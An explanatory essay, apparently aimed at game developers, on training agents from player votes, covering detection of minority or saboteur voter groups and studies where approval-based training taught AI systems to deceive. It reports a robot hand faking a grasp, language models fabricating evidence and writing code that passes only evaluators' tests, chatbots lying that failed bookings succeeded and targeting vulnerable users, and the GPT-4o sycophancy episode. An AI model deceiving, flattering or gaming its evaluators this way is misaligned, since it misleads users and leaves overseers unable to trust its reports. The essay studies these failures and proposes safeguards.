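If the developer knows who cast each vote, the votes can also reveal who disagrees. Chhan and colleagues tried this with the spectral method, which weights voters by how their votes correlate with each other's. When two groups want opposite things, their votes tend to be negatively correlated, so the smaller group gets low or negative weights.

In one experiment, 15 simulated voters judged a one-legged robot. Eleven wanted it to run forward and four wanted it to jump high. After 25,000 steps of training, the robot often didn't jump well in the clips where it ran well. The weights then separated the two groups of voters, with a boundary near zero.

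In a larger test with 110 voters in one group and 40 in the other, a clustering program correctly found two groups without being told how many to expect. Chhan and colleagues then combined the votes within each group. The resulting labels matched the majority's preferences every time and the minority's about 99% of the time.

After 100,000 steps, the two groups voted too similarly to be told apart. The robot had learned to run and jump at the same time, so the clips that pleased one group also pleased the other. A developer doesn't have to choose between groups when the same behaviour satisfies both, but should look for minorities early, while the agent's behaviour still divides people.

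Every simulated voter judged every pair of clips, but viewers who vote six times can't. Chhan and colleagues also adapted the method from earlier work on "cartels" that try to mislead everyone else, and it can't distinguish a minority with its own taste from a group of saboteurs. The developer therefore has to look at the clips that the group preferred. A group that consistently chooses high jumps probably likes them, while one that consistently chooses a robot lying on its face is probably trying to sabotage the training.

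### Separate companions, mixtures and the worst-off group

Once the developer has found two groups, the votes don't determine what to do about them. Chhan and colleagues leave the question open, but mention balancing the groups' wishes, training a reward model for each group, or letting people set the weights. They also cite methods that maximise the satisfaction of whoever is least satisfied. For the two companions, the main options compare as follows:

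| Choice | Enjoyment of the 60% | Enjoyment of the 40% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A for everyone | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| B for everyone | 0 | 5 | 2.0 |
| Each behaviour half the time | 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| Best mixture for the worst-off group | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Each group's favourite | 1 | 5 | 2.6 |

Training a separate companion for each group works best because nobody has to compromise. But each companion learns from only part of the votes, and a small group may not supply enough. The developer also has to guess which companion a newcomer would like, or let newcomers choose from a menu. Separate models don't help when several players share one companion, which is why Cobot had to blend its users' policies.

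A single agent can mix the two behaviours, which gives both groups something. The table assumes that people enjoy a pet half as much when it behaves the way they like half the time, which is doubtful if it switches at random. A pet that is lively outdoors and calm at home might please both groups more than the table suggests. To train this pet, the developer needs to record where the pet was for each vote.

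Protecting the worst-off group prevents the majority from leaving a minority with nothing. In the table, the agent would behave like A five times in six, because B's supporters get so much enjoyment from the remaining sixth. But this lowers the average well below that of B alone. The size of a group makes no difference, so 1% of players could have as much influence as the other 99%. If the 1% are saboteurs, the developer would be training the agent to satisfy them. Siththaranjan and colleagues similarly warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

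### A hand that only seemed to hold the ball

Even players who all want the same thing can reward the wrong behaviour if they can't see what the agent is doing. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot trained with Christiano and colleagues' method, in which people compared clips of its behaviour. The robot was supposed to grasp an object, but it learned to put its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping it.

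The robot didn't need to intend to deceive anyone. Suppose that early in training, 1% of its attempts are real grasps and 2% only look like grasps from the camera's angle. People approve of both, so two thirds of the approved attempts are fakes. Training makes both kinds more common, and if fakes are easier to repeat, they replace the real grasps.

More voters would not have helped, because they would all have watched through the same camera. Errors that viewers share are already a problem in ordinary vote counts, but training makes them worse. If an illusion of perspective is rare in a random sample of clips, it hardly affects the result. But an agent trained on approval produces more of whatever people approve of, so clips with the illusion become common.

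OpenAI solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the picture, which made it easier to judge depth.

### When wrong answers became more convincing

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured the same effect with paid evaluators and language models, the kind of program behind chatbots. In one task, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, the model wrote a program and evaluators had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. The researchers knew the correct answers and paid evaluators more for judging correctly.

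They trained the models in three ways. For the reading task, they used one reward model based on people's judgements of similar arguments and another based on votes from Chatbot Arena, the public ranking site. For programming, they rewarded the model when its program passed the two simplest tests, because evaluators tended to check programs with a few simple tests of their own.

| Task and training signal | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong answers that evaluators approved, before and after | Evaluators' overall error rate, before and after |
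|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Evaluators approved of the trained models' answers more often, but those answers were hardly more likely to be correct. In the first row, evaluators ended up wrong more than half the time, so a majority vote among them would probably not have helped.

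The researchers found that error rates rose for 71%, 76% and 90% of evaluators in the three set-ups. The result therefore did not come from a few gullible people, and giving more weight to the better evaluators would probably not have helped much. The evaluators had not become lazy either. On the programming task, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests.

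On the reading task, the trained models made up more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. On the programming task, the model wrote programs that were harder to read but passed the tests that evaluators wrote. In one example, its program passed 27% of the full set of tests. A program from before training passed 58%, and its mistake was easy to spot.

The models were small by today's standards, and the evaluators had little time. But stream viewers have even less time, and Wen and colleagues gave the models no instruction or reward intended to make them misleading.

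### Picking out the users who are easiest to please

An agent that interacts with its judges can also learn how they differ. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models on thumbs up and thumbs down from simulated users. In one set-up, the user asked the chatbot to book a ticket, but the booking tool always failed. The user couldn't see the failure and tended to give negative feedback when the chatbot admitted it. The chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded.

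In another set-up, users talked about problems such as drug use, as they might with a therapist. The researchers made 2% of the users easy to influence. These users gave positive feedback when the chatbot encouraged their harmful habits, while the rest rewarded sensible advice. The chatbot learned to recognise the 2% from the information it had about them and encouraged their habits, while still giving everyone else appropriate replies.

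Overall figures can easily hide this. If a chatbot fails all of the 2% and only one in 100 of the others, it still treats 97% of its users well. The trained models often scored no worse than before on standard tests of flattery and toxic language.

Williams and colleagues tried two ways of preventing the problem. First, they added examples of safe behaviour, which made up as much as 75% of the training data. This reduced the harmful behaviour only slightly but improved scores on the standard tests. They also used another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking task the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and began to talk users out of their trips, which the filter was less likely to detect.

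All the users were simulated, and the researchers chose situations where they expected manipulation. The study therefore shows that training can produce targeting when a few users reward it, but not how many real users would do so. Williams and colleagues consider it plausible that some would, for example because they like being told they are right or don't foresee the consequences.

Williams and colleagues expect this problem to get worse if every player has a separate model, which is an argument against such models even though they suit differences in taste well. A companion trained on one player's votes could learn exactly what makes that player press "yes", and no other player's votes would counteract it. A companion trained for a large group would learn less about each player's weaknesses.

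### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A related problem affected real users in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in its chatbot ChatGPT. The update made the model noticeably sycophantic, meaning that it tried to please users even when it should have disagreed with them. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

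The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. According to OpenAI, this signal is often useful, but users can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI also changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations and gave it more recent data. Each change looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

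Before the release, OpenAI had tested the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. The update also did well in automated tests, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because users had responded well, and later called that decision wrong.

The release began on 24 April and reached everyone the next day. By 27 April it was clear that something was wrong, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night to limit the damage. On 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

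This is OpenAI's own early assessment, and the company had made several changes at once, so the assessment doesn't show how much of the problem came from the votes. It does show that many sincere votes didn't reveal the problem. The users who tried the update liked it, and a larger trial of the same kind would probably have made OpenAI more confident in its mistake.

The studies by Wen and colleagues and by Williams and colleagues, like the GPT-4o case, involve language models, so they apply to games only by analogy. A game pet that can only move and bark has fewer ways to mislead people than a chatbot, which can argue, flatter and lie. Players also find out quickly whether a teammate has opened a door. But a teammate could learn to rush towards players who were never in danger because they thank it for rescuing them. Game characters that talk to players are much closer to the chatbots in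 these cases.

### Fresh votes and longer clips

The most direct evidence from games concerns what happens when a reward model gets no fresh votes. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* reports a 2018 experiment in which researchers froze reward models from successful training runs and trained new agents on them from scratch. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents found loopholes in the reward models, and the predicted reward rose dramatically while the real score collapsed.

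When the researchers kept adding new comparisons during training, the agents sometimes exploited the reward model, but only temporarily. Once an agent used a loophole often, the loophole appeared in the clips, and judges could mark it as bad.

This works when people can see that the reward model is wrong. It would not have exposed the robot hand, because people comparing new clips from the same camera would have approved of the fake again. Developers need fresh votes, but they also need a way to show voters what they are missing.

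A longer clip can expose a trick that doesn't last. For example, a hand that only seems to hold a ball can't lift it. In simulated robot tasks, Christiano and colleagues found that longer clips were more useful per comparison than shorter ones, but less useful per frame watched. With very short clips, people spent much of their time working out what was going on. A sensible compromise is the shortest clip that includes the result of the action, which may be two seconds for a jump and a minute for a rescue.

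Asking later has a similar effect. The user whose ticket doesn't exist will eventually find out, so a thumbs up given at the airport would mean more than one given in the chat. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the April update, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and planned to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. But Williams and colleagues expect that, as training methods improve, agents trained for long-term approval could also learn to manipulate users more effectively over the long term. They couldn't test this because training on longer conversations was too unstable.

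### Rewarding results and mixing in the score

Another response is to reward what the agent achieved instead of how its behaviour looked. Wen and colleagues tested this by training models on whether their answers were correct. The answers became more accurate, and when they were wrong, they misled people far less often. A game can often check results too, because its program tracks whether the object moved or the teammate survived.

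Just telling people to judge results is less effective. In the 2018 Atari study, paid raters were told to judge only the outcome visible in each clip, but they still preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction. This trapped the agent in repetitive behaviour, because it could repeatedly earn approval for heading somewhere promising without ever getting there.

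A check on results also has to be hard to pass without doing the task. The two simple tests in the programming experiment measured results, but the model learned to pass them without writing correct programs. For an AI teammate, "the player survived" is a poor test of a rescue if most players would have survived anyway. The developer could compare how often players survive in similar situations with and without the teammate's help.

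If the game keeps score, the developer can combine it with approval:

$$R = w \cdot \text{score} + (1-w)\cdot \text{approval}$$

Suppose a real rescue gets a score of 1 and an average approval of 0.7, while a showy fake gets a score of 0 and an approval of 0.9. If score has weight $w$ and approval has weight $1 - w$, then at $w = 0.5$ the real rescue is worth 0.85 and the fake 0.45. At $w = 0.1$, the real rescue is worth 0.73 and the fake 0.81. The real rescue is worth more only if $w$ is above one sixth.

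OpenAI's account of GPT-4o suggests that the balance between reward signals matters, since the signals it added seem to have weakened one that was limiting sycophancy. A developer who adds another approval signal should therefore check that the existing safeguards still have enough weight. But the game score can't discourage flattery that doesn't lower it, and an agent can also exploit the score, as the boat in CoastRunners did by circling to collect bonus items.

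### Experts with the power to stop a release

Experts noticed something wrong with GPT-4o before its release but couldn't say exactly what. OpenAI has since committed to blocking releases over problems with a model's behaviour, even when the only evidence is testers' impressions and user trials look good. A game studio could adopt the same rule, because otherwise a favourable vote from thousands of players will nearly always outweigh the doubts of a few designers.

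Wen and colleagues point out that developers who check a few examples themselves may be misled in the same way as the evaluators. They also tried an automatic detector that looks for signs of wrong answers in a model's internal activity. The detector had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers deliberately trained to write faulty programs, but it did little better than guessing on their own model.

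An audit is therefore most useful when the auditors have information that the voters lacked. In the reading experiment, for example, the people who supplied the correct answers had no time limit. In a game, auditors can replay a match from any angle, read the log of what the agent did and compare how it treats different kinds of player. The comparison should include small groups such as beginners, because a sample of average players would rarely contain the few whom an agent has learned to exploit. An audit is less useful for judging whether the pet is good company, because an auditor who spends several evenings with it can only add one more person's opinion on whether it becomes tiresome.
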